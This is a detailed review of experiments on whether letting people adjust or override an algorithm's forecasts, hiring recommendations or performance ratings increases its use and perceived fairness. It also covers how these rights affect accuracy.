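Each manager made 20 hires and earned £2 if a randomly chosen one was right. They then decided whether to replace their choices with the algorithm's, and 34% did. On average they had got 11.2 out of 20 right, hardly better than guessing, and believed they had got 11.5. Men, but not women, overestimated their scores. When managers learned how many hires they had got right before deciding, 50% delegated, and the effect was largest among the most overconfident. Seeing the algorithm's formula made no difference (32% delegated).

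Dargnies and colleagues attribute the low rate of delegation to overconfidence. The average overestimate was small, though, so some managers may simply have been struck by how close to chance they performed. The feedback also covered only the managers' own mistakes, whereas in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing an algorithm's mistakes put people off algorithms.

Both groups preferred a human to an algorithm, the workers narrowly and the managers by about two to one. But the experiment didn't offer an algorithm whose decisions a manager could reverse, so it measures demand for a human decision-maker rather than a human reviewer.

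### Is it enough that a human can overrule the algorithm?

Newman and colleagues had 189 online participants read about how a company set its year-end bonuses. Depending on the version, an algorithm set them alone, the HR team set them alone, the algorithm set them and the HR team could adjust them by up to 10%, or the HR team set them and could consult an algorithm. Participants rated the two processes led by the HR team about half a standard deviation fairer than the two led by the algorithm. Newman and colleagues conclude that people still feel the algorithm decides when humans can make only small adjustments.

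The evidence for that is a little weak. The comparison pooled the adjustable algorithm with the one nobody could adjust, and with only about 47 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. Participants also read that the HR team could adjust the bonuses, but not whether it had.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closer to separating a human's power to override from the use of that power. Each of their 1,598 participants, recruited online in the US, rated one procedure as applied to ordering police searches, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees in towns.

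| Procedure | Who analyses the case | Can a human decide otherwise? | Fairness (1–7) | Perceived accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Human | Yes | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, human always reviews | Algorithm, and human every time | Yes | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes reviews | Algorithm, and human in some cases | Yes | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | Algorithm | No | 4.64 | 4.83 |

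In both versions with a reviewer, the official had full discretion to depart from the algorithm. Perceived fairness was 0.20 points higher than with the algorithm alone when the official usually just followed it, and 0.56 points higher when the official analysed every case. Most of the gain therefore came from the official's analysis rather than from the right to overrule. The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint.

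Participants also thought the thorough review was the most accurate procedure. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for perceived accuracy, most of the review's advantage over a human deciding alone disappeared. The algorithm's disadvantage stayed about the same, so fear of mistakes can't be the main reason people dislike decisions made without a human.

None of these decisions was about a job, though school admissions come closest because they also select among applicants. A study of job seekers found somewhat different results. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. From each pair, participants picked the system they would rather have evaluate them. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that they chose a system.

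| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| System wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can have a human re-examine a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
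| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers thus valued a human decision-maker about as much as sparing 20 in every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. When the AI only makes suggestions, a person can still advance an applicant whom the software ranks low, but when the AI screens first, no human ever sees that application. Yet job seekers preferred the first arrangement by just 3 points, so they valued the human almost as much when that person couldn't help the applicants most in need of an override. The preference did not grow when the system made more mistakes.

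People also valued the right to appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have wanted it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues think that applicants may also value such procedures as a sign of respect. They cite older experiments in which people saw a decision as fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to change anything. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many errors, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

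The two studies are easier to reconcile if people assume that a human who makes the final decision also reads the application carefully. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study could assume this, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told some of theirs that the official usually relied on the algorithm, and the ratings fell. Applicants may therefore view an employer more favorably for giving a human the final say only until they learn how little that person does. Neither study showed participants a human reversing a recommendation, so it is unclear whether visible overrides would increase trust or make the algorithm look unreliable.

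Some studies found no benefit from involving a human. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which adding a human supervisor to loan decisions did not change how fair people thought the process was. They suggest this is because that human only supervised, while the human in their own study made the decision. In another loan study, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

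### From ratings to behaviour

Employers will want to know whether people apply, accept offers and stay, and attitudes are a poor guide to this. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers how legitimate they found AI hiring and whether they intended to apply to employers that use it. Intention averaged 3.24 on a five-point scale and legitimacy 2.85. The two answers were closely correlated (.65), but about 8% of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring and intended to apply anyway. People also may not act on the intentions they report in a survey.

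*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. In this online experiment, participants wrote job applications and decided whether to submit them to a human evaluator, a large language model, or one of two combinations of the two. Fewer people applied when a language model was involved, even alongside a human, and the drop was larger among women. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose job seekers could choose between AI alone and AI with a human but never a human alone. People can prefer AI with a human reviewer to AI alone and still prefer a human alone to both.

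A field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found the opposite effect on women. When applicants knew that AI would assess them, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed. In an accompanying survey, women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Workers in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues also thought that managers would favour men more than the algorithm would. How people react to an algorithm seems to depend a good deal on what they expect from the human who would otherwise judge them, so people who fear a prejudiced manager have little reason to want that manager to be able to override the algorithm.

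*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a field experiment, is the largest study of real applicants. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision.

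Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), they accepted offers at a similar rate, 18% more of them started work, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. The last two figures compare shares of all applicants, so new employees were about as likely to stay for a month whether or not the AI had interviewed them.

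Being interviewed by an AI therefore did not lead applicants to turn down jobs or leave them, even though they found the voice agent less natural. This is reassuring for employers, but it is weak evidence about the right to override, because the AI only collected information and humans made the decisions for all applicants. People who need an entry-level job may also put up with a procedure that a senior marketing manager would not. Newman and colleagues found that the university's employees felt slightly less committed to their employer when they read about the algorithm (3.63 against 3.80 on a seven-point scale), but they did not measure whether anyone left.

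eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants picked the AI interviewer when a firm let them choose. Convenience may explain much of this, because an AI interview was quicker to book. The figure is striking next to the surveys, but it reflects applicants' choice of who interviews them, not who makes the hiring decision.

An applicant's choice of interviewer can also count against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the same experiment. Applicants tend to choose the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger, so their choice gives the employer information about their ability. If the employer ignores this information, more applicants get hired, including some who are a poor match. If the employer uses it, stronger applicants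 gain and weaker ones lose, even when everyone knows that the choice counts. Weaker applicants would then be better off if the firm assigned them an interviewer at random.

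## Does the right to change a forecast make people use it?

The argument that managers will accept an algorithm if they can change its results rests mainly on three experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants in the experiments forecast how well American high-school seniors had done on a standardised maths test, and did not manage or judge workers.

Each forecast was a percentile, so 70 meant scoring better than 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each real student, including race, the family's socio-economic position, favourite subject and the number of friends who were not going to college. A statistical model, estimated from data on thousands of seniors, made forecasts from the same nine facts. Participants read that it was "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts" and that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on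 average. If the students' ranks covered the whole range evenly, guessing 50 for every student would miss by about 25 on average, so the model was useful but far from exact.

### A little control goes a long way

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory could earn a $5 bonus if their forecasts missed by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, so matching the model's usual accuracy earned $2.

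Before forecasting the percentiles of 20 students, participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who could not change the model's forecasts made larger errors and earned less because they relied on their own forecasts more often, not because they were worse at forecasting.

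A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's number. Nobody in the fourth group had an average error above 28 percentiles, so seeing the number seems to have prevented the worst results.

The second experiment tested how much control people need over a model's forecasts to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them a dollar and offered a bonus of up to 50 cents. When people could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2.

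A limit of 2 percentiles lets someone change a forecast of 60 to anything from 58 to 62, which hardly matters when the model misses by 17.5 on average. People who believe they can spot the model's mistakes have a good reason to prefer a model they can correct, but that explanation is less convincing when the correction can be only this small. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast and care little about how much. However, groups of about 200 are too small to rule out a difference of several points between the limits, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that a limit of 1 or 20 might have given a different answer.

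People also changed forecasts by much less than they were allowed to. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 percentiles, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. If people with a limit of 10 wanted to move forecasts by 5, one would expect people with a limit of 5 to go to the limit most of the time, but they didn't. People may have used the limit to judge how large a change was reasonable.

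In this experiment, many more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts within a limit of 10 than when they couldn't change them, but the group's final forecasts were not detectably closer to the model's. The extra users brought the group's forecasts closer, and everyone's adjustments moved them away again. The final forecasts were clearly closer only with limits of 5 and 2. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts still made smaller errors than the group that could not.

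### After people have seen the model's errors

In both experiments, people chose before they had any experience with the model. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had shown that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, so the third experiment, with 818 people on Mechanical Turk, had two rounds of ten forecasts each.

In the first round, participants had to use the procedure the researchers assigned them. Half used the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use them freely. People who could not change the forecasts were less satisfied with the procedure than the other two groups. People limited to 10 percentiles were no less satisfied than those who could use the forecasts freely. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that the procedure had worked well.

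Everyone then learned the average error of the first ten forecasts and chose a procedure for the second round. They could use their own forecasts, the model's unchanged forecasts, or the model's forecasts with their own adjustments, which were limited to 10 for some people and unlimited for others. More than 80% of people in every group chose the model in some form, although they had just seen how much it erred, with or without their adjustments. The adjustable version was the most popular choice in every group.

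Experience adjusting the model's forecasts also seems to have made the model more attractive. Of those who could change its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. They also rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. But people who had used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they did not learn how inaccurate they would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference. If so, managers might come to trust a formula partly by learning how often they are wrong.

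The second-round errors show how much the choice of procedure mattered.

| Procedure chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model's forecasts, used freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between 17.90 and 18.20 could easily be chance, so small adjustments neither helped nor hurt. People who relied on their own forecasts did about as well as if they had predicted 50 for every student. Participants chose their own procedure, so the people in each row may differ in other ways. But they were randomly offered either the limited or the unlimited version, and those offered the limited one made smaller errors overall. That is fairly good evidence that a limit protects accuracy when people have no information that the model lacks.

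### The effect is not special to algorithms

Dietvorst and colleagues also gave 2,014 people a choice between the model's forecasts and those of another person with no special expertise, and told them that both missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could not change the forecasts, and others could move them by up to 5 percentiles.

The right to adjust raised use of the model from 46% to 69%, and use of the other person's forecasts by about as much, from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing in advance to forecasts that aren't their own, and the right to adjust makes the commitment easier whether the forecasts come from a formula or a stranger. This fits older research showing that people give advice less weight than it deserves.

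If so, the right to adjust does not remove a distrust specific to algorithms. Fewer people used the person's forecasts when they could change them (41%) than used the model's when they could not (46%). The check suggests that much of what the right to adjust overcomes is a reluctance to give up one's own judgment, rather than the algorithm aversion named in the paper's title. The distinction matters less to an employer than to a psychologist, since the manager ignores the formula in either case.

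### When people must choose between an algorithm and a person

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people cannot choose to rely on themselves. Their online experiment used the same student profiles and statistical model, with 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. For each block of five students, participants chose whether to get recommendations from the model or from another person. The two sources' recommendations for any student differed by at most 2 percentiles, and participants knew that both were equally accurate on average.

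In one group, the recommendation automatically became the participant's forecast, and participants chose the model 66% of the time. In the other group, participants could change the recommendation as much as they liked before submitting it, and they chose the model about 7 percentage points more often. Participants therefore preferred the algorithm even when they couldn't change its recommendation, though one might have expected aversion. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) also describes the evidence on algorithm aversion as mixed.

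That is a much smaller effect than Dietvorst and colleagues found, and their check with another person's forecasts helps explain why. In Zurich, the right to adjust applied to both sources. If it makes a person's forecasts more acceptable by about as much as it does a model's, most of the effect should cancel out when people choose between the two. The remaining 7 points need some caution. Participants who could adjust got the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, so their choice counted for less than that of participants who could not adjust. The researchers did this to compare how people treat chosen and imposed recommendations.

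The right to adjust made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people handed over the forecast and 18.0 when they could change it. Participants who could make changes altered 63% of the recommendations, and the average change across all recommendations, including those left unchanged, was 6.9 percentiles. They were still more confident in the forecasts they submitted, with an average rating of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those who could not make changes.

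Sele and Chugunova also looked at whether people stepped in when the recommendation was far off. They counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles off, which was true of the worst quarter. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. Their changes were also smaller for the large errors (9.6 percentiles) than for the rest (11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to serve as an emergency brake.

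However, participants could hardly have done much better, because they had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. A student whom the model placed at 60 but who scored 20 looked on paper like other students it placed at 60, so the profile did not reveal the error. The gap of 4 percentage points is small, and the safer reading is that people could not tell large errors from small ones. This result offers little evidence about reviewers who can see something the model can't, such as a typing mistake in an applicant's work history.

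### Why one experiment finds a gain in accuracy and the other a loss

The two papers reach opposite results on accuracy because they compared the adjustable model with different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forecast better when they could adjust the model, while Sele and Chugunova found that they forecast worse.

In the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, more than half of the people offered an unchangeable model refused it and made their own forecasts, which were much less accurate. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts persuaded many more to use it, which improved accuracy by more than their adjustments reduced it. In the Zurich experiment, participants who turned down the algorithm got an equally accurate recommendation from a person. Greater use of the algorithm therefore could not improve accuracy, and the experiment could only show the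 harm from adjustments.

In the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, when participants had to use the procedure they were given, people who used the model unchanged also made smaller errors than people who could adjust it freely. The loss was small, with an average bonus of 19 cents for the unchanged model and 18 cents for free adjustment.

The errors in the table above give a rough idea of how the gain and the loss add up. Suppose that 47 out of 100 people use the model unchanged, with an average error of 18.2, and that the other 53 rely on themselves, with an error of 24.5. The average for all 100 is

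0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5

Now suppose that a right to adjust raises the number of users to 71. If their changes did no harm at all, the average would fall to

0.71 × 18.2 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 20.0

The 71 users could each add about 2.1 percentiles of error before this gain disappeared. Free use added 2.05 in the third experiment, which would erase nearly all of the gain. Changes of up to 10 percentiles added no measurable error, so almost all of it would remain. In Zurich, free adjustment added only 0.6. This calculation is illustrative because it combines figures from two experiments and from people who had picked their own procedures, but it shows that the net gain depends on how much error users add.

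If everyone has to use the model, the 53 people who would have relied on themselves use it too, and any error that adjustment adds is a loss with no gain in adoption to offset it. An employer that can make its managers follow a formula is in this position. If managers can quietly ignore the formula, the situation is closer to the first two experiments. Most employers are probably somewhere between the two.

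The gain from bringing people back to the model also depends on how much more accurate the model is than they are. The gain was large here because participants forecasting on their own did about as well as a constant guess of 50.

### Do other researchers get the same result?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task, registering their plan in advance. Their 280 participants, recruited online, predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average, compared with average demand of 190. When participants could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

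*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 157 students at a German university of applied sciences forecast a share price that averaged about €100. When students could not change the algorithm's forecasts, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% when they could move each forecast by up to €5. They changed forecasts by €2.11 on average, less than half the amount allowed. Allowing changes raised average pay by only 26 cents, from €9.42 to €9.68.

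| Experiment | Task | Largest change per forecast | Chose the algorithm: no changes | Chose the algorithm: limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Test scores | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | Test scores | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, check | Test scores | 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Share prices | €5 | 44% | 69% |
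| Bohlen and colleagues | Bicycle rentals | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

The first experiment looks like the exception. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who accepted it by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 to 25 points in the other experiments. The difference comes mostly from the unusually small share who accepted the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share who accepted an adjustable model was similar in every experiment, and between a quarter and a third of people refused the model even when they could adjust its forecasts.

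In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) reported difficulty repeating the effect with participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for paid studies. In their full 2023 paper, they write that their results only partly confirm the benefit of letting people change the outcome. The effect therefore seems real but does not always appear, even in the kind of online experiment that produced much of the evidence for it.

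*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 estimates from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, reducing aversion by 0.55 standard deviations, but that figure does not measure the effect of a right to override. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of approaches such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which lets people change a result.

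Replications have also tested alternatives to changing the result, such as adjusting the algorithm's process. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide how much weight the algorithm should give to one of its four inputs, the mood of investors. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% of those who could change nothing and 69% of those who could change its results. Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences between 58% and the other two figures could be due to chance. Participants also knew that investor mood influenced the price less than the other three inputs did, which made the chance to adjust its weight less attractive.

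Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could choose its training method, but not when they could change its inputs. Control over both the process and the result did not make people more willing to use it than control over either one alone. It is hard to tell from two experiments which choices people find meaningful.

The other alternative is to show people how the model works. Bohlen and colleagues gave half of their participants graphs of how each input raised or lowered the predicted number of rentals. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be chance. In the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, seeing the formula made no clear difference either. But Bohlen's participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did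 not check whether anyone had studied them. They estimate that reliably detecting an effect this small on accuracy would take about 1,300 people, so their experiment does not prove that explanations are useless.

Their results on free use differ somewhat from those of Dietvorst and colleagues. On average, people who could change the bicycle predictions without limit missed by 100.0 bikes, those with a limit of 50 missed by 109.5, and those who could change nothing missed by 128.3. The difference between free and limited use could be chance, but the limit clearly brought no advantage. One likely reason is that everyone in the free-use group saw the model's predictions, while the quarter of the limited group who refused the model never did.

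A limit on changes keeps users close to the forecast but has no effect on people who have opted out of using it. An employer might therefore gain more by showing the forecast to every manager than by asking managers whether they want it. Most departures from the model made the errors larger, but not all were harmful. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions.

### From test scores to workers

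Students' test scores suit an experiment because each forecast can be checked against an undisputed result, and participants in these experiments could not influence the scores. An employee's performance usually has no undisputed measure. Employers often rely on a supervisor's rating given months later, and the supervisor may be the same manager who overrode the algorithm. A manager who hires a favourite against the algorithm's advice can make the override look right by giving that person better assignments and a generous rating.

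The experiments also gave participants and the model identical information. A manager has met the candidate, may have spoken to a former employer, and knows that the team needs someone who can work with a difficult client. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, so a tight limit on adjustments could do harm in those cases. But managers also form impressions that predict nothing, and an experiment with nine facts on a screen can't show whether these impressions or the useful information would influence their adjustments more.

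The incentives differ too. Participants earned more when their forecasts were more accurate, but they had no colleagues to persuade, reputation to protect or relationship with the students. The experiments therefore leave out most of the reasons that managers give for resisting a formula. The right to adjust forecasts might increase use of the formula more among managers than among participants because it protects managers' standing, or less because managers want much more than a token amount of control. Dietvorst and colleagues write that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

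A hiring decision depends on how candidates compare, unlike a forecast of a test score, so changing a forecast can decide who gets a job even if it barely affects the average error.

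## Does the same hold for hiring and performance ratings?

Researchers at the University of Groningen have tested the right to adjust in selecting job and university applicants, and found that it makes people feel much more in control but only slightly more willing to use a formula. Three accounting researchers in Australia have tested it in performance ratings, where its effect seems to depend on whether managers may change the score or the calculation.

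### Students who compared five procedures

In the first Groningen experiment on autonomy, Neumann and colleagues had 150 students predict the first-year grades of five university applicants. The students saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, and knew how well each of these predicts grades. They made their predictions in four ways: in their heads, by choosing separate weights for each applicant's information, by choosing one set of weights for all applicants, and by changing a statistical model's predictions as much as they liked. Finally, they imagined a model whose predictions they could not change.

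The students felt about equally autonomous in the first four procedures and much less so in the last. They were also more willing to use any procedure that gave them a say than to use the fixed model. Neumann and colleagues report these gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, so that results from questionnaires with different scales can be compared.

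One set of self-chosen weights was rated higher than the fixed model on perceived autonomy (d = 1.17) and willingness to use the procedure (d = 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the self-chosen weights would be higher than a random rating of the fixed model about 80% of the time on autonomy and 65% of the time on willingness, compared with 50% if d were 0.

A second experiment with 192 students found larger gaps (d = 1.35 and 0.81). This time the students predicted the grades of ten applicants and could change the model's predictions only within limits. Half of them did not learn how well each piece of information predicts grades. They still preferred every procedure that gave them a say, including limited adjustment, to the fixed model, as in the forecasting experiments.

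In both experiments, the model predicted grades better than the students did with any of the other procedures, and those procedures hardly differed from one another. Knowing the predictive value of each piece of information made the students' own weights only slightly better. But a correlation calculated across five or ten applicants varies a lot by chance, so the experiments could easily have missed differences between the procedures. Neumann and colleagues considered self-chosen weights and adjustment promising, but wrote that their results did not clearly show how to reconcile autonomy with validity.

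The differences in willingness may also be overstated. Each student rated all the procedures and almost certainly noticed that only one gave them no say. That was also the only one they had imagined using rather than actually used.

### People with hiring experience

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, avoided this problem by giving each participant only one procedure. They recruited 269 people with hiring experience on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Budzynski (2022) reports in a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions*, that 62% were American and 32% Indian, and that participants averaged about six years of hiring experience. Participants earned $3.65 and could win up to $5 more for good predictions.

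An airline had given 236 applicants for a job as ticket agent a test of general mental ability, a conscientiousness questionnaire and an unstructured interview. After three months, a supervisor had rated the performance of those it hired. The researchers chose 40 of them and used a formula that weighted the ability test at 53%, conscientiousness at 28% and the interview at 19%. These weights came from a published meta-analysis, so an employer with no data of its own could have used the same formula.

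The first group predicted each applicant's performance holistically. The second saw the formula's prediction first and could change it freely. The third chose its own percentage weights, which a computer then applied to all 40 applicants. The fourth could only look at the formula's predictions. The fourth column of the table again assumes that predictions and performance follow a bell curve.

| Procedure | People | Average validity | Above-average predictions that are right | Lowest and highest individual validity | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
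|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 54 | .16 | 55% | −.27 to .42 | 3.48 |
| Formula, freely adjusted | 93 | .28 | 59% | −.20 to .44 | 3.42 |
| Own weights | 79 | .31 | 60% | .19 to .37 | 3.38 |
| Formula alone | 43 | .36 | 62% | same for all | 3.19 |

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from consistency. The participants' own weights were worse than those from the meta-analysis, but applying them consistently raised validity from .16 to .31, three quarters of the gap between holistic prediction and the formula. Even the worst set of weights, at .19, did better than the average person predicting holistically. Some participants beat the formula using their own judgment, but an employer can't easily tell in advance who will, and among 54 people a few would do so by luck.

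People who adjusted the formula's predictions were less accurate than the formula alone but still much more accurate than people who never saw its predictions. They may have adjusted less than a manager would at work, because all participants had read that adjusting a formula's predictions usually makes them less accurate. Choosing weights was slightly more accurate than adjusting predictions, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing weights also avoids singling anyone out, provided the manager doesn't know whom the weights favour. The participants chose theirs before they saw any predictions, but a manager who already has the applicants' scores could try out weights until a favourite came first.

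The experiment also tested part of the idea that a right to adjust protects a manager's reputation. Participants imagined that colleagues knew how they had made the hiring decision, and rated how much control and competence those colleagues would see in them. Compared with participants who had only the fixed formula, those who could adjust it or choose the weights expected colleagues to think they had much more control (d = 0.96) and were more competent (d = 0.77). The researchers did not ask any colleagues, but managers' expectations of what colleagues would think might still put them off a formula.

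The fear of looking replaceable did not fall, however. It averaged 2.99 on a five-point scale with the fixed formula and about 3.17 among those who could adjust it or choose the weights, a difference that could easily be chance. The lack of a drop counts against the theory that managers resist formulas out of this fear and that a right to adjust relieves it.

Willingness to use the procedure averaged 3.40 in the two groups with some autonomy and 3.19 in the group with the fixed formula, a difference of only 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28, SD = 0.74). A random person from the groups with autonomy would be more willing than a random person with the fixed formula about 58% of the time. The 95% interval for d runs from 0.00 to 0.56, so the true effect could be nothing or as large as in the first student experiment. Budzynski compared all four groups at once and found no detectable difference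 in willingness.

Budzynski suggests that the instructions may have reduced the difference, because everyone had read that formulas predict better than intuition. Reading this may have made people more willing to use the fixed formula, or led them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People's answers to the different questions about willingness were also poorly correlated, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

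The group sizes raise another doubt. If everyone had an equal chance of ending up in each group, there should have been about 67 people in each, and groups of 43 and 93 are far too uneven to be chance. People probably dropped out, or failed the checks for attention and speed, at different rates in different groups. If the people who left the fixed-formula group were those who disliked having nothing to decide, its remaining members would be unusually tolerant of formulas, and the experiment would understate the value of autonomy.

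According to Budzynski, Nolan found in 2012 that the method of prediction affected how competent and autonomous people felt, but not their willingness to use it. Nolan and Highhouse did find an effect on willingness in 2014, which was highest when the organisation prescribed which criteria to cover in interviews and the manager decided how to combine them. Budzynski's explanation is that such a manager can hardly be blamed for using the wrong criteria and can still take credit for the choice.

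In *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, a later overview of their work, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) conclude that letting decision-makers keep their autonomy encourages them to use algorithms. In both Groningen studies described here, the evidence for this is participants' stated willingness to use algorithms. Unlike the forecasters in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the participants never had to choose a procedure and bear the consequences. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer also recommend training, but its effect was short-lived, according to *Marvin Neumann*, a page on Neumann's 2023 dissertation by the Dutch graduate school IOPS.

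### When the algorithm gives an employee a low rating

The participants in Groningen would never meet the applicants, so they had no reason to prefer one to another. Managers who rate their own staff do, because they must explain a low rating to the employee and then keep working with them. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys studied this situation in *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, an experiment that *The Accounting Review* published ahead of print in January 2026, according to the University of Western Australia, where Lin works.

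UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a study in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. The algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers and a low one to others. Some managers could not adjust the algorithm at all, some could adjust its final score, and some could change the weights it gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

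About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, and around 42% did when it recommended a low one. Further analysis linked this selective adherence to managers' concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm had technical faults. If an algorithm rated 50 employees high and 50 low, and managers used it at these rates, they would follow 30 of the high ratings and 21 of the low ones. A firm that looks only at overall use would see that managers use the tool about half the time, but not that they set aside 29 of the 50 low ratings.

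Managers often give high ratings even without an algorithm. UNSW Business School cites studies in which 60% to 70% of employees typically received one of the top two ratings, whatever the actual distribution of performance. An employer may buy a scoring tool to correct this, in which case it most needs managers to accept the low ratings. With a tool in place, inflated ratings may also look more objective.

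Managers who could adjust the final score were no more likely to use an algorithm that had given them a low rating than managers who could change nothing. When managers could change the weights, 63% used the algorithm despite a low rating, about the same share as among managers with a high rating. Neither kind of control made a difference to managers with a high rating, since they accepted it as it was.

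These figures come from small groups, with about 40 managers in each of the six combinations of two ratings and three levels of control. The difference between two groups of this size has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 22 percentage points, about as large as the whole effect of adjustment in most of the forecasting experiments. So the finding that output adjustment failed is weaker evidence than it seems, and the size of the gain from process adjustment is also uncertain. Still, the direct comparison between the two favoured process adjustment, according to *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, the version that Lin and colleagues presented at an accounting conference in 2022.

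### Why a small adjustment may not be enough

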